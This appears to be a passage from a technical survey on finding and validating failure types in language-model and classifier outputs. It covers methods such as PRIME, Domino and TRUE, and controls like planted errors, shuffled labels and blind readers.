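Both methods form groups and then look for words to describe them. *PRIME* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2023) argues that these descriptions often don't fit, because distance in a representation is an unreliable guide to meaning. In two image collections with labelled attributes, the paper reports pairs of images that shared many attributes but lay far apart, and neighbouring images that shared none. A cluster may therefore have no common property that a person could name, but a language model asked to describe it will still produce a description.

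Their method, PRIME, reverses the order. A pretrained tagging model lists what each image contains, such as "grass", "snow" or "black". For each class of image, the method tries every combination of up to four tags and keeps a combination as a failure mode if it meets three conditions:

- Enough images have all the tags, for example at least 30.
- The classifier's accuracy on these images is well below its accuracy on the whole class, for example by 30 percentage points.
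- Every tag is necessary, so removing any one of them gives an easier set of images. The required difference is 10 points for two tags, 5 for three and 2.5 for four.

One classifier recognised 86.2% of all ape images but only 41.9% of those tagged "black", "hang" and "branch". Accuracy was higher on images with only one or two of the three tags. The tags themselves serve as the description, so nobody has to write one separately, and anyone can apply it to new images by running the tagger again.

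With about 100 tags per class, there are about 4 million combinations of up to four tags, and some will have low accuracy by chance. Rezaei and colleagues therefore checked the combinations on images not used in the search. The drops in accuracy mostly persisted, especially for combinations found under stricter conditions. Rezaei and colleagues also report that their descriptions are more coherent and specific than those from Domino and the method by Jain and colleagues, although models that compare images with text scored the descriptions.

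Because PRIME starts with words, it can only find errors that those words describe. A tagger for word problems might produce the tags "train", "waiting time" and "two speeds", and PRIME could then show that problems with a waiting time are hard. To find the error "omits the waiting time", it would need a tag for something missing from the answer, and somebody would have to think of that tag beforehand. Clustering doesn't have this limit. PRIME's minimum number of images also excludes rare error types, as a minimum cluster size does.

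### Do the methods recover known patterns?

In an earlier study, users who learned automatically generated descriptions of GPT-3.5's weaknesses answered exam questions no more accurately with its help than before. Stringham and colleagues investigated three possible reasons: there were no patterns to learn, the methods didn't find them, or the study measured the wrong thing.

To see whether patterns existed, the researchers used categories that people had already assigned to the questions, such as the school subject or the skill required. With a threshold of one wrong answer for every two right ones, GPT-3.5 had five failure patterns in the collection of school maths problems, covering 37.6% of its errors, and two in a set of health exam questions, covering 36.7%. In the mathematics exam questions, all five subjects met the threshold. They excluded one school skill with 0% accuracy so that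 it wouldn't distort the comparison, although it was a clear failure pattern. A lack of patterns was therefore not the problem for these models and datasets.

They then tested whether four methods could recover these patterns without seeing the categories:

- Direct gives a language model all the failed questions and asks what they have in common.
- D5 gives it both failed and passed questions and asks how they differ.
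- IntegrAI, the method behind the unsuccessful teaching attempt, finds regions of an embedding space with many errors. A language model describes each region and revises the description using similar questions from outside it.
- Mapper graphs group the questions with the Mapper algorithm, merge neighbouring groups that are rich in errors, and have a language model describe the result.

A second language model scored how well each known pattern matched the closest generated description, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). Its scores differed from a human judge's by 0.05 points on average. A description that scored 4 was usually good enough to teach, while one that scored 3 often left out something important. The table lists the average scores when the methods saw only the questions, with the number of known patterns in brackets. The first five rows cover school maths problems, and the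 last two cover GPT-3.5 on exam questions.

| Errors of | Direct | D5 | IntegrAI | Mapper graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (1) | 3.00 | 2.67 | 3.00 | – |
| GPT-3.5 (5) | 3.67 | 2.40 | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet (7) | 2.86 | 3.29 | 3.00 | 3.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus (4) | 3.92 | 3.33 | 3.00 | 3.67 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (7) | 3.66 | 3.43 | 3.05 | 3.00 |
| GPT-3.5, mathematics (5) | 4.47 | 2.93 | 2.40 | 4.53 |
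| GPT-3.5, health (2) | 3.50 | 2.83 | 2.67 | 1.67 |

No method was reliable. Direct did best in four of the seven cases and tied for first in a fifth, while IntegrAI never scored above 3.25, even with the model's reasoning as additional input. The researchers conclude that poor discovery is the weak point and may explain why the earlier teaching attempt failed.

Direct beat D5 in six of the seven cases, although it sees no passes that could correct its descriptions. The known patterns here are topics, such as abstract algebra, so a method can score well by naming the topic. In the mathematics exams, every subject counted as a failure pattern, so the passes came from the same five subjects as the fails. Comparing the two would cancel out most of what the test rewarded. The result is therefore weak evidence of which method would find an error such as "omits the waiting time". The scores also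 ignore descriptions that match no known pattern, so a method could invent several false patterns without losing points.

### Teaching the patterns to users

To address the third possible reason, Stringham and colleagues measured whether people could predict when the model would fail, instead of counting correct answers. A person may correctly decide not to trust the model on a question but still be unable to answer it alone, so the number of correct answers wouldn't rise.

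Twenty people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, said for each of 20 exam questions whether they would use the model, would not use it, or were uncertain. They then learned the unsuccessful study's descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses, practised with feedback and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 people improved, and the effect was large (0.88 standard deviations, p = 0.0009). Accuracy rose by an average of 0.11 for people with graduate-level training in computer science and 0.20 for the others.

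Much of the gain may come from one kind of question. Five questions matched none of the descriptions, and the right response was to recognise that none applied. Accuracy on these was 0% before the teaching, when nobody had seen the descriptions, and 63% afterwards. If they made up a quarter of each person's questions and counted towards the overall score, they alone would have raised it by 0.16, about as much as the whole average gain. No comparison group judged the questions twice without being taught, so the study also can't separate the effect of the descriptions from the effect of practice.

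The effect of the descriptions varied by subject. Participants' accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts and from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics, both of which the descriptions mentioned. But on moral scenarios it fell from 64% to 12%. Participants had learned that the model does well on questions related to sociology, and they apparently assumed that this included moral questions. Their predictions of failure on these questions dropped from 16 to 3. Similarly, many probably applied a warning about quantitative calculations to questions on machine learning, where accuracy fell from 50% to 8%.

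So a description can mislead people even if it is true of the cases it came from. Stating where it stops applying, based on near misses and passes, might have prevented some of these mistakes. Testing a description on a few readers before using it more widely would at least reveal them.

### One label per failure

After naming the error types, people usually want to know how common each one is. If each failure gets only one label, the counts depend on which label takes priority when several apply, as they did with the invented answers and Beesetty's data.

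Prejzner (2026), in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, ran into the problem when testing how well compressed Polish language models use software tools. The paper lists failure labels assigned by order of priority as one of four artifacts that shaped its conclusions. Its arithmetic tasks show how such a label can hide an error. The checker accepted final answers only as text, so it rejected a correct average temperature given as a plain number and tagged the failure as a format violation with a missing answer. Another 31 failures of the same model had the same tags, but their numbers were also wrong, for example 59 instead of 46.4. A rule that put format first would count all of these as format errors, even though 31 of the answers would still fail after the format was fixed.

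The alternative is to ask about each description separately, so that one failure can count towards several types. Huang and colleagues allow this, both by recording several errors in one run and by letting a failure match several descriptions. But separate questions have a drawback of their own, because readers sometimes accept a description that doesn't apply, and this inflates the counts of rare types most. Let r be the share of true cases that a reader accepts and f the share of other cases that the reader wrongly accepts. If a share p of the failures has the error, the reader will report a share

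q = r × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose the reader accepts true descriptions 90% of the time and wrong ones 16.7% of the time, like the annotators in the agent study. Of the 300 invented failures, 60 dropped a condition. The reader would report 54 of these and 40 of the other 240, for a total of 94. Solving for p corrects the count:

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

With q = 94/300, this gives 0.20, or 60 failures. The wrong descriptions in the agent study were deliberately similar to the right ones, so f would normally be lower. Someone has to check a sample by hand to estimate r and f, and this is also the only way to find out whether a description is clear enough to use.

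### Taxonomies written by a language model

In nearly all of these methods, a language model writes the descriptions. It can also read the failures one by one and write the whole list of error types, without an error classifier, clusters or sparse features. ErrorMap produced its 17 categories this way.

Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, compared lists of error types made by a language model with lists made by people. In their method, the model first reads each failure, together with the task and the reference answer, and explains the single most important problem. It then goes through the explanations in order, assigning each problem to a type already on the list or, if none fits, adding a new type with a name and a short description. The final report gives the number of failures of each type.

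The researchers explained 297 failures from 12 datasets by hand and grouped the explanations into types. The datasets included translation, school maths and medical questions. Another language model then judged whether the automatic explanation of each failure matched the human one.

| Model explaining the failures | Explanations that matched |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion parameters | 68.7% |
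| GPT-4o | 66.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 55.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 30.7% |

The best models, from 2024 and early 2025, explained about two thirds of the failures correctly, and newer ones may well do better. But the test was easier than real use. The annotators skipped answers with several problems, answers whose reference seemed wrong and answers they couldn't judge. The failures also came from fairly weak models, whose mistakes are often obvious, such as replying to a rude sentence instead of rewriting it politely. The judging model agreed with a person in roughly 85% to 90% of cases, so the figures are approximate.

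Chirkova and colleagues conclude that the generated reports resemble the human ones. In the two reports they print, the types overlap, but the generated names are less clear than the annotator's. For example, the annotator wrote "reply instead of detoxification", while GPT-4o's list has "Non-Toxicity Commentary Deviation", which few readers could apply without the longer description. The method's results could also depend on the order of the failures, since the first few determine which types exist when it reaches the later ones.

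A reader who sees the question, the answer and the reference can notice when a label is wrong, whereas an error classifier trained on the labels would learn to predict the wrong label. For the biomedical questions, the annotator's types included correct answers that had been marked wrong but differed from the reference only in wording.

### Is the error classifier needed?

Two of the studies compare reading by a language model with learned grouping on the same data. In the tests by Stringham and colleagues, asking a language model directly usually worked better than describing regions of an embedding space. The robot study described earlier had a similar result when a language model and BERTopic grouped the same explanations. But neither study's representation was trained on the verdicts, so these results are evidence against clustering general-purpose embeddings, not against the error classifier.

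Petrak and colleagues trained a representation, and it did better than prompting. In their system, SEEED, a small language model summarises a conversation, focusing on possible errors. Two encoder networks read the conversation and the summary, and a clustering algorithm that allows partial membership assigns an error type. If the type is new, the language model writes a definition from the conversations in that group, using three definitions of known types as style examples. The table lists the accuracy on error types absent from training for three collections of conversations, in the first of three settings.

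| Method | FEDI | ABCEval | Soda-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Phi-4, a smaller language model, fine-tuned | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| KNN-Contrastive, encoder | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| SynCID, encoder | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| LOOP, encoder | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| SEEED, encoder | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.39 |

SEEED beat GPT-4o by 23 to 43 points here, and by 5 to 20 points in the second setting. Its lead over the best of the other encoders was much smaller, at most 8 points, and on one collection an older encoder did slightly better. The advantage over GPT-4o seems to come mainly from training an encoder on errors, not from the details of SEEED. However, the training data was labelled with the type of every known error, which is far more information than a pass-fail label. The comparison may also favour the encoders, which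 only have to group similar unknown errors, while a prompted model has to name each error.

Therefore, neither study answers the question for pass-fail labels. To answer it, researchers would need to derive one set of descriptions from a classifier trained only on verdicts and another from a language model that reads the same failures, then have independent readers apply both sets to new outputs. Until someone runs this comparison, the choice has to be based on the information available to each method.

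Reading the failed answers directly is the sensible place to start when there are a few hundred of them, written in plain language and each with a reference. It needs no training data, and 300 failures are few for training a network. It can also find an error type with only six cases, which an error classifier would probably drop, and it produces sentences that people can check.

The error classifier has an advantage over a language model when outputs are hard to read. A language model can't read a robot's joint movements as it reads an essay, and it may miss errors in a long proof or agent log that is too difficult for it. The classifier only needs enough examples of passes and fails. It can also detect patterns that a reader would overlook, such as the double colons in AI-written peer reviews, and it can score millions of outputs with little compute.

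A language model that explains one failure at a time relies on its existing criteria for mistakes, and it may report clumsy wording that also appears in hundreds of passing answers. The error classifier learns from passes as well as fails, so it favours properties that predict the verdict, including shortcuts. One way to combine them is to have a language model propose descriptions, apply each to both fails and passes, and check whether the classifier still predicts failures that no description covers. Those failures are worth grouping and reading next.

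## Testing whether a named error type is real

A name such as "omits the waiting time" is a hypothesis with three parts, and each needs its own test. New failures should contain the same mistake, the mistake should cause answers to fail, and the pattern should come from the outputs rather than from how a method happened to group them.

### Wrong verdicts

The easiest check is to grade some members of the group again, because a faulty grader can create a very consistent group. Subhnil and colleagues found that their grading program had marked some correct maths answers as wrong because the model wrote "true" where the answer key had "yes". It also failed answers it couldn't parse. A discovery method could easily group the "true" answers together, and a reader could accurately describe them as "answers true or false to a yes-or-no question". That description would also predict which new answers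 are marked wrong, even though the mistake is in the grading.

These errors affected a sizeable part of one experiment. The researchers trained a classifier to separate problems that were too hard for the model from problems where a single step had ruined the solution. They used two sizes of the language model Qwen3 and gave the classifier one supposedly failed solution per problem. That solution was not a verified failure in 13.6% of problems for the smaller model and 20.3% for the larger one.

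In the invented example, a grader that rejected 5% of the 700 correct answers would add 35 of them to the 300 fails. Those 35 would make up about 10% of all fails and might well be named as an error type.

### New cases and blind readers

A description has to fit cases that neither its writer nor the error classifier has seen, so researchers should set some cases aside before training. After training, the method flags some of the failures among these cases. Researchers mix the flagged failures with other failures and passes, remove the verdicts, and give all the answers to at least two readers who know only the description. Readers who know which answers the method flagged may look harder for the error in them.

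The new outputs should also come from new problems. Most problems in the data from Subhnil and colleagues had four solutions. When the researchers split the data by solution instead of by problem, 97.6% of the validation solutions shared a problem with the training set. The classifier's AUC for predicting the verdict barely changed (0.817 against 0.814 for the smaller model), so it didn't reveal the overlap. But the estimated gap between the classifier's miss rates for two types of failure was 8.5 percentage points, compared with 3.7 when the sets shared no problems.

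Suppose readers find the named error in 17 of 20 flagged failures. The Wilson interval shows how uncertain this proportion is:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed proportion, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.85 and n = 20, the interval runs from about 64% to 95%, so 17 out of 20 is consistent with a description that is wrong for a third of the group. With 170 out of 200, the interval would narrow to between 79% and 89%. For 17 out of 20, the simpler formula p ± z √(p(1 − p)/n) would give 69% to 101%, but a proportion cannot exceed 100%.

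### Passes that contain the same "error"

The next test is to count how often the error occurs among passes, which rules out properties common to all outputs. Suppose a random sample shows that the named error occurs in 85% of fails but also in 60% of passes. In the invented data, that would be 255 fails and 420 passes, so 62% of the answers with the supposed error would be correct. Answers with the error would still fail more often than answers without it (38% against 14%), but the error would be a poor explanation of why they fail.

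An error that is common among passes may still be real, because the checker may not test for it. For example, a checker that compares only numbers would pass a correct number with the wrong unit. An error that the checker doesn't test for doesn't explain the verdicts.

The best evidence that this test matters comes from research on slices, which are sets of inputs that share a property and that a model handles badly. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computer science students groups of photographs, many of which contained an object, such as broccoli or a giraffe, that a model had failed to detect. Some groups came from the discovery methods Domino and PlaneSpot, and others were random samples of the model's errors. The students gave 180 descriptions of where they thought the model did badly.

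The researchers then looked for photographs that fitted each description, and found at least 15 for 136 of the descriptions. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than its accuracy on photographs of the same object in general.

| Source of the group | Correct descriptions | Photographs that fitted, out of 20 shown |
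|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Groups from PlaneSpot and Domino looked equally coherent, but descriptions of Domino's groups were correct more often. Only Domino's lead over random errors was statistically significant. Among descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, about the same as the 61% for all descriptions of groups from the two methods. So the fact that a description fits its group is little evidence that it identifies a weakness.

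Johnson and colleagues suggest that the methods cause this problem because they search for groups with many errors. Such a method might pick out the photographs of broccoli on pizza that the model got wrong and leave out the many that it got right. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore treats slice discovery as a source of hypotheses and tests each one by trying to find all the examples that fit the description, whether or not the model got them right.

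The study also shows why one person's description isn't enough. Three students saw each group. For the groups from the two methods, all three students gave equivalent descriptions only 25% of the time, and they gave three different descriptions 30% of the time.

### Planted errors

The tests so far start from a type that the method found, so they can't show what it missed. To test for misses, researchers can plant errors of a known type. In the invented example, they could change the unit in each of 60 correct answers and run the checker to confirm that the answers now fail. They would keep the list of changes secret, train the error classifier on the new verdicts, and run the whole procedure to see whether a group or feature matches the list.

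In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) built the largest early test of this kind. Each of its 1,235 settings has a dataset, a model and at least one known slice. The data are photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They created weaknesses by making a subclass rare, tying the label to another property, or giving a subclass wrong labels. Their method, also called Domino, found 36% of the slices, while earlier methods found at most 23%. It named the slice exactly in 35% of the settings.

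A trained model can also have weaknesses that nobody planted, and a method that reports one of these would seem to have failed. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore also simulated models whose errors outside the known slice were random. These simulations leave no other pattern to find, but they make the test less realistic.

The usual score in these tests is precision at 10, the share of a group's ten top-ranked members that belong to the true slice. It can be perfect even if the method finds only ten of 60 planted errors. *CB-SLICE* (2026) adds the share of the true slice that falls in the matching group. *GH-ESD* (2025) points out that predicted and true slices may split or merge, which can make this second score hard to interpret. For example, if a method splits a planted "wrong units" type into "km instead of m" and "kg instead of g", each group contains only part of the planted type, although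 both groups are useful.

Precision at 10 also favors methods that produce many groups, because it scores each true slice by its best match. Suppose 60 of 300 failures belong to a planted type. A random group of ten contains two of them on average, but the best of 20 random groups contains four or five, which gives a score of about 0.45. Any reported score should therefore come with the score of an equal number of random groups of the same size.

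Another remedy is to count false discoveries. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) introduced SpotCheck, a test that makes this possible because its images are artificial and the researchers control all the model's weaknesses. The model must decide whether an image contains a square, and the researchers induce errors by varying properties such as the background or an object's colour. They found that discovery methods do better when the model has only one weakness, so tests with a single planted error type can overstate how well a method works. It is better to plant several types at once, including a rare one and two that sometimes occur together.

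Methods rank differently on different tests. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) notes that PlaneSpot outperformed other methods on SpotCheck, which came from the same paper as PlaneSpot. But *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) compared four methods on 886 public settings with rare, correlated and mislabelled slices, and PlaneSpot usually came last, while the paper's own method came first. A good result on someone else's planted errors is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a new dataset, so researchers should plant errors in their own data.

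### Traces left by planting

Planted errors can be much easier to find than natural ones. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined benchmarks that test whether a language model can identify the step or agent responsible for a failed run. One of them, Who&When Pro, creates errors by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and letting the run continue.

A simple classifier trained on word frequencies was given each step's reasoning separately, so it couldn't compare a step with the rest of the run. It still found the faulty step in all 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games. The language model GPT-4.1, which was given the whole run, found 58.8% of the faulty steps. The classifier also found 95.2% of the faulty steps in 3,276 runs of smolagents, a second agent system in the benchmark.

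Phrases such as "repetitive loop" recurred in the faulty steps, but removing them left the classifier's accuracy on ALFAgent at 98.4%. The classifier's largest weights were on common words such as "already", "so" and "now". After another language model reworded the faulty steps, the classifier still found 273 of 285. The mistake may be plain enough to recognise from the step alone, or the steps may contain traces of the added instruction. Xu and Gao could not distinguish between these explanations.

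The planted errors also left a more obvious trace in ALFAgent's runs, because the agent's recorded reasoning stopped after the error in 310 of the 311 runs. Language models fine-tuned on these runs learned to rely on the missing reasoning. They found at least 99.7% of the errors, but that share fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps. For models without this fine-tuning, the share fell by at most 9 points.

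A second benchmark, AFTraj, contains both planted and natural errors. The table lists how often four methods identified the first faulty turn.

| Method | 108 planted errors | 55 natural errors | All 163 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word classifier, one turn at a time | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| Classifier on a language model's hidden states | 77.8% | 30.9% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% | 60.7% |

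Both trained classifiers did much worse on natural errors than on planted ones. Part of the difference may come from the tasks, since all the errors in coding tasks were planted and most of those in agentic tasks were natural. Among agentic tasks alone, the word classifier's gap shrank from 45.7 points to 12.5, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. A larger experiment on 468 agentic failures supports the idea that planting errors leaves traces in the words. On planted errors, a word classifier beat one that saw only features such as a turn's position and length (64.2% against 44.6%), but not on natural ones (58.1% against 63.1%).

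Recovering a planted error type may only show that the method can detect the planting. To guard against this, researchers can use the same procedure to make harmless edits to other passing answers. If a language model inserts wrong units into 60 answers, it should also rewrite "km" as "kilometres" in 60 answers that stay correct. A group that contains both sets reflects the editing. Researchers can also train a simple word classifier to distinguish planted errors from natural errors of the same type. If it succeeds easily, the planted errors are a poor substitute for natural ones.

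Failure on planted errors is easier to interpret. A method that misses them despite such traces will probably miss natural errors of the same type.

Scoring can also hide poor results when a failure can have several errors or culprits. On a third benchmark, Aegis, the task is to name all the faulty agents in a conversation. Blaming every agent earned an F1 of 49.2%, nearly the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. But GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set in 20.7% of conversations, while blaming every agent did so in 1.5%. A method that assigns every error type to every failure could benefit from a lenient score in the same way.

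### Repairing only the named error

An error can be more common in failed cases than in passed ones without causing the failures. To test whether the error causes them, researchers can repair only that error, then rerun the checker and the error classifier. Together, the two results distinguish a real cause from a shortcut.

| | Classifier's score for failure falls | Classifier's score stays the same |
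|---|---|---|
| The answer now passes | The error caused the failure, and the classifier responds to it | The error caused the failure, but the classifier relies on something else |
| The answer still fails | Another error remains, or the classifier responds to a harmless property | The repair gives no evidence for the named type |

Cutting a harmless sentence from a long answer may lower the score without changing the verdict, as one would expect if the score relied on a shortcut based on length. But repairing only one of two real errors in an answer has the same effect, so researchers should repair the errors both separately and together.

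It is better to compare logits than probabilities. In the two-unit network, repairing a wrong unit lowers the logit by 4 whether or not the answer also contains a slip. The probability of failure falls from 88% to 12% if the wrong unit was the only error, but only from 99.8% to 88% if there was also a slip.

Some repairs change more than the error itself. Correcting "7 × 8 = 54" also means correcting every later number that depends on 54, and restoring a dropped condition makes the answer longer. The comparison should therefore include an edit of similar size that leaves the error in place. For this reason, when Xu and Gao tested whether language models relied on the wording of a faulty step, they also reworded the step before it.

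Researchers can correct one step in an agent's run and let the run continue from there. Some runs would succeed on another attempt anyway, so researchers also need to restart runs from the same point without the correction. Only the difference between the two success rates is evidence that the named error is real.

### Adding and removing failure conditions

In *TRUE* (Yang, 2026), a language model compares wrong solutions to similar problems with reference solutions and proposes conditions that may lead to failure. The method adds these conditions to cases that the judged system solved, removes them from cases it failed, and recomputes the correct answers where necessary. It then measures how the changes affect whether the system is right.

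Because the conditions can combine, TRUE assigns each one a Shapley value, which is its average effect over all the orders in which the conditions could be added:

φᵢ = Σ_S |S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

K is the number of conditions, S runs over all sets that don't include condition i, and v(S) is the result when the conditions in S are present. Suppose an answer has both a wrong unit and a slip, and v is 1 for a fail. Whichever error is added first changes v from 0 to 1, and the other changes nothing, so each gets a Shapley value of ½. Repairing only one error at a time would leave the verdict at fail and make both look harmless. The drawback of Shapley values is the number of combinations to test, which is already 32 for five conditions.

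In one set of maths problems, the condition with the largest effect was "Area Calculation", with a value of 0.37. In a set of logic problems, it was "Overlooking Constraints", with 0.25. "Overlooking Constraints" describes a mistake, but "Area Calculation" could just describe a kind of problem that the system often gets wrong. An intervention can show that a condition has an effect without showing what the system does wrong. The conditions in TRUE also come from a language model that reads the solutions, so the results don't show that a classifier trained on verdicts would find them.

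### New seeds and new samples

An error type that disappears when researchers retrain the error classifier may be an accident of one run. For example, features from sparse autoencoders can change with the random seed alone. The simplest test is to repeat the whole procedure with several seeds and data samples, then apply each run's results to the same new outputs. Comparing which outputs each run marks is safer than comparing the types' names, because two names can refer to the same failures.

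Yang repeated the TRUE procedure three times on samples of 5, 10, 20 and 40 cases from each of six sets of problems. One measure of agreement was Jaccard similarity, the number of conditions two lists share divided by the number of distinct conditions across both. Average similarity ranged from 0.59 to 1.00. Two lists of five conditions that share four have a similarity of 0.67, so most conditions usually reappeared.

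Their order of importance was much less stable. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relationship and −1 for the reverse order, averaged between 0.00 and 0.71. With samples of 40, it was between 0.33 and 0.44. For five conditions, a tau of 0.4 means three of the ten pairs switch order, so the ranking isn't reliable enough to decide what to fix first. Yang concludes that the method identifies failure conditions reliably from as few as 10 to 20 cases, which may be true of the list. But the language model that proposes the conditions may tend to propose the same categories whatever the data, which would make the lists agree even if the categories were wrong.

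Changing only the seed can hide a larger source of variation, the training labels. Subhnil and colleagues trained two classifiers on the same hidden states of the larger model. One learned only from final verdicts, and the other also learned from how often continuations of failed solutions reached the right answer. They then compared pairs of failed solutions, in which one had been ruined by a single step and the other would probably be fixed by another attempt. The classifier trained only on verdicts scored the ruined solution as more likely to be correct in 76% of pairs, and the other classifier did so in 40%.

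The two classifiers also differed in how they weighted the steps of a solution, whether they could use later steps, and how long they trained, so the labels alone may not explain the reversal. Whatever the cause, someone who had trained only one classifier could have mistaken its ranking of the two types for a property of the hidden states. A type that matters should therefore persist under reasonable changes to the classifier's design as well as its seed.

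Stability alone doesn't make a type real, since shortcuts and splits by topic can be stable too.

### Untrained networks, shuffled labels and simple features

Control experiments test whether training on the verdicts contributed anything. In the first control, researchers run the same grouping procedure on an untrained network with the same architecture. Even random weights preserve some of the similarity between inputs, so answers about trains may still lie close together. If the named type also appears in the untrained network's groups, its discovery didn't depend on the verdicts. If the error classifier started from a pretrained language model, researchers use that original model as the control instead.

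Shuffling the pass-fail labels before training breaks their link to the answers, so any "error types" that still emerge must come from the inputs or from the grouping and naming. Shuffling only among answers on the same topic is a stricter control because it preserves each topic's failure rate. If the real procedure does no better than this shuffled version, it may have learned only which topics are hard. One shuffle isn't enough because its result varies by chance. If the real result beats all of 19 shuffles, the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05.

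Simple predictors are the most revealing control in the studies that used them. Subhnil and colleagues decided in advance that a classifier had to beat the best predictor that did not use hidden states by 0.05 AUC. Their classifier for verdicts reached 0.81 with both models. A predictor based on eleven features of the text, such as the number of sentences and the frequency of backtracking, reached 0.78 with the smaller model and 0.77 with the larger, so the classifier fell short of the required margin with both models.

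Their classifier for failure types did slightly better. It was trained on labels of the failure types, so it is not an example of discovery from pass-fail labels. The table lists its AUC for separating problems beyond the model's ability from problems where one step ruined the solution.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier for failure types | 0.667 | 0.721 |
| Best predictor without hidden states | 0.618 | 0.666 |
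| Difference | 0.049 | 0.055 |
| Difference without doubtful labels | 0.065 | 0.083 |

The classifier met the margin with the larger model and just missed it with the smaller one. Both uncertainty intervals included 0.05, so these results don't show that the method works better on larger models. Removing problems with doubtful labels increased the difference, but it also removed more problems of one type than the other, which may have changed how hard the task was.

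The classifier did better on transcoder features than on the original hidden states. Its input was almost a million features, 40 to 64 times as many numbers as the hidden states contain. The researchers suspect that this greater width explains part of the advantage, but they did not test a random encoding of the same width as a control.

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, directly measured what hidden states add to error prediction. They predicted errors by two language models on two cybersecurity tasks: recalling the identifiers of known weaknesses and attack techniques, and answering multiple-choice questions. Their baseline combined the question, the answer, its format, the model's token probabilities and its consistency over repeated attempts. The table lists the AUC.

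| Model and task | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Llama, recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

On the recall task, hidden states added almost nothing to the baseline, although they reached an AUC above 0.91 on their own. With Qwen, the identifier in the answer alone gave an AUC of 0.98. The largest gain, on Llama's multiple-choice responses, fell from 0.060 to 0.039 when Li and colleagues added the full text of the responses to the baseline, so part of that gain reflected a weak baseline.

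These hidden states come from the judged system, but the same comparison works for an error classifier. Researchers can predict the verdict from topic, length and word counts, then add the score for the named type and see whether the prediction improves on new problems. If it doesn't, the type may only repeat information already in the simple features. This comparison is still needed when researchers use knockoffs, because shortcuts can pass a knockoff test.

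Predictions of where an error occurs should also be compared with a simple rule. Subhnil and colleagues trained a classifier to find the step that ruined a solution and compared it with a rule that always guesses the same fraction of the way through the solution. With the smaller model, the classifier was within two steps of the correct one in 46.3% of cases, and the rule was in 46.9%. The classifier did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs.

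### How much testing each use requires

A wrong hypothesis wastes an hour of someone's reading time, but a wrong safety claim can lead to the release of a system that fails in a way nobody looked for. Safety claims are also harder to support because they often concern the absence of an error type. If readers find no case of an error type in 300 randomly chosen outputs, the upper 95% confidence limit on its frequency is still about 1%, even if they missed none.

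A claim that a method has found all the serious error types needs evidence about what the method misses. If the method recovers 8 of 10 planted types, the 95% Wilson interval for its recovery rate runs from 49% to 94%, and the rate for natural errors may be lower.

| Intended use | Tests required | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hypotheses | Regrade some members and compare fails with passes | This removes grading errors and properties common to all outputs at little cost |
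| Counting error types | Regrade a sample; have blind readers apply every description to a random sample of all failures, allowing several types per failure; repeat with new samples | Flagged failures alone don't show how common a type is, and rankings can change between samples |
| Choosing a repair | Regrade the failures, compare them with passes, confirm the type on new cases, and repair the named error alone and together with others | A common error may not be the cause of failure, and a second error can cancel the benefit of fixing the first |
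| Supporting a safety claim | Apply all the tests above, plus several planted types with harmless edits as controls, new seeds and classifier designs, an untrained network, shuffled labels and simple features; report results on natural failures separately | The claim depends on what the method misses as well as on what it finds |
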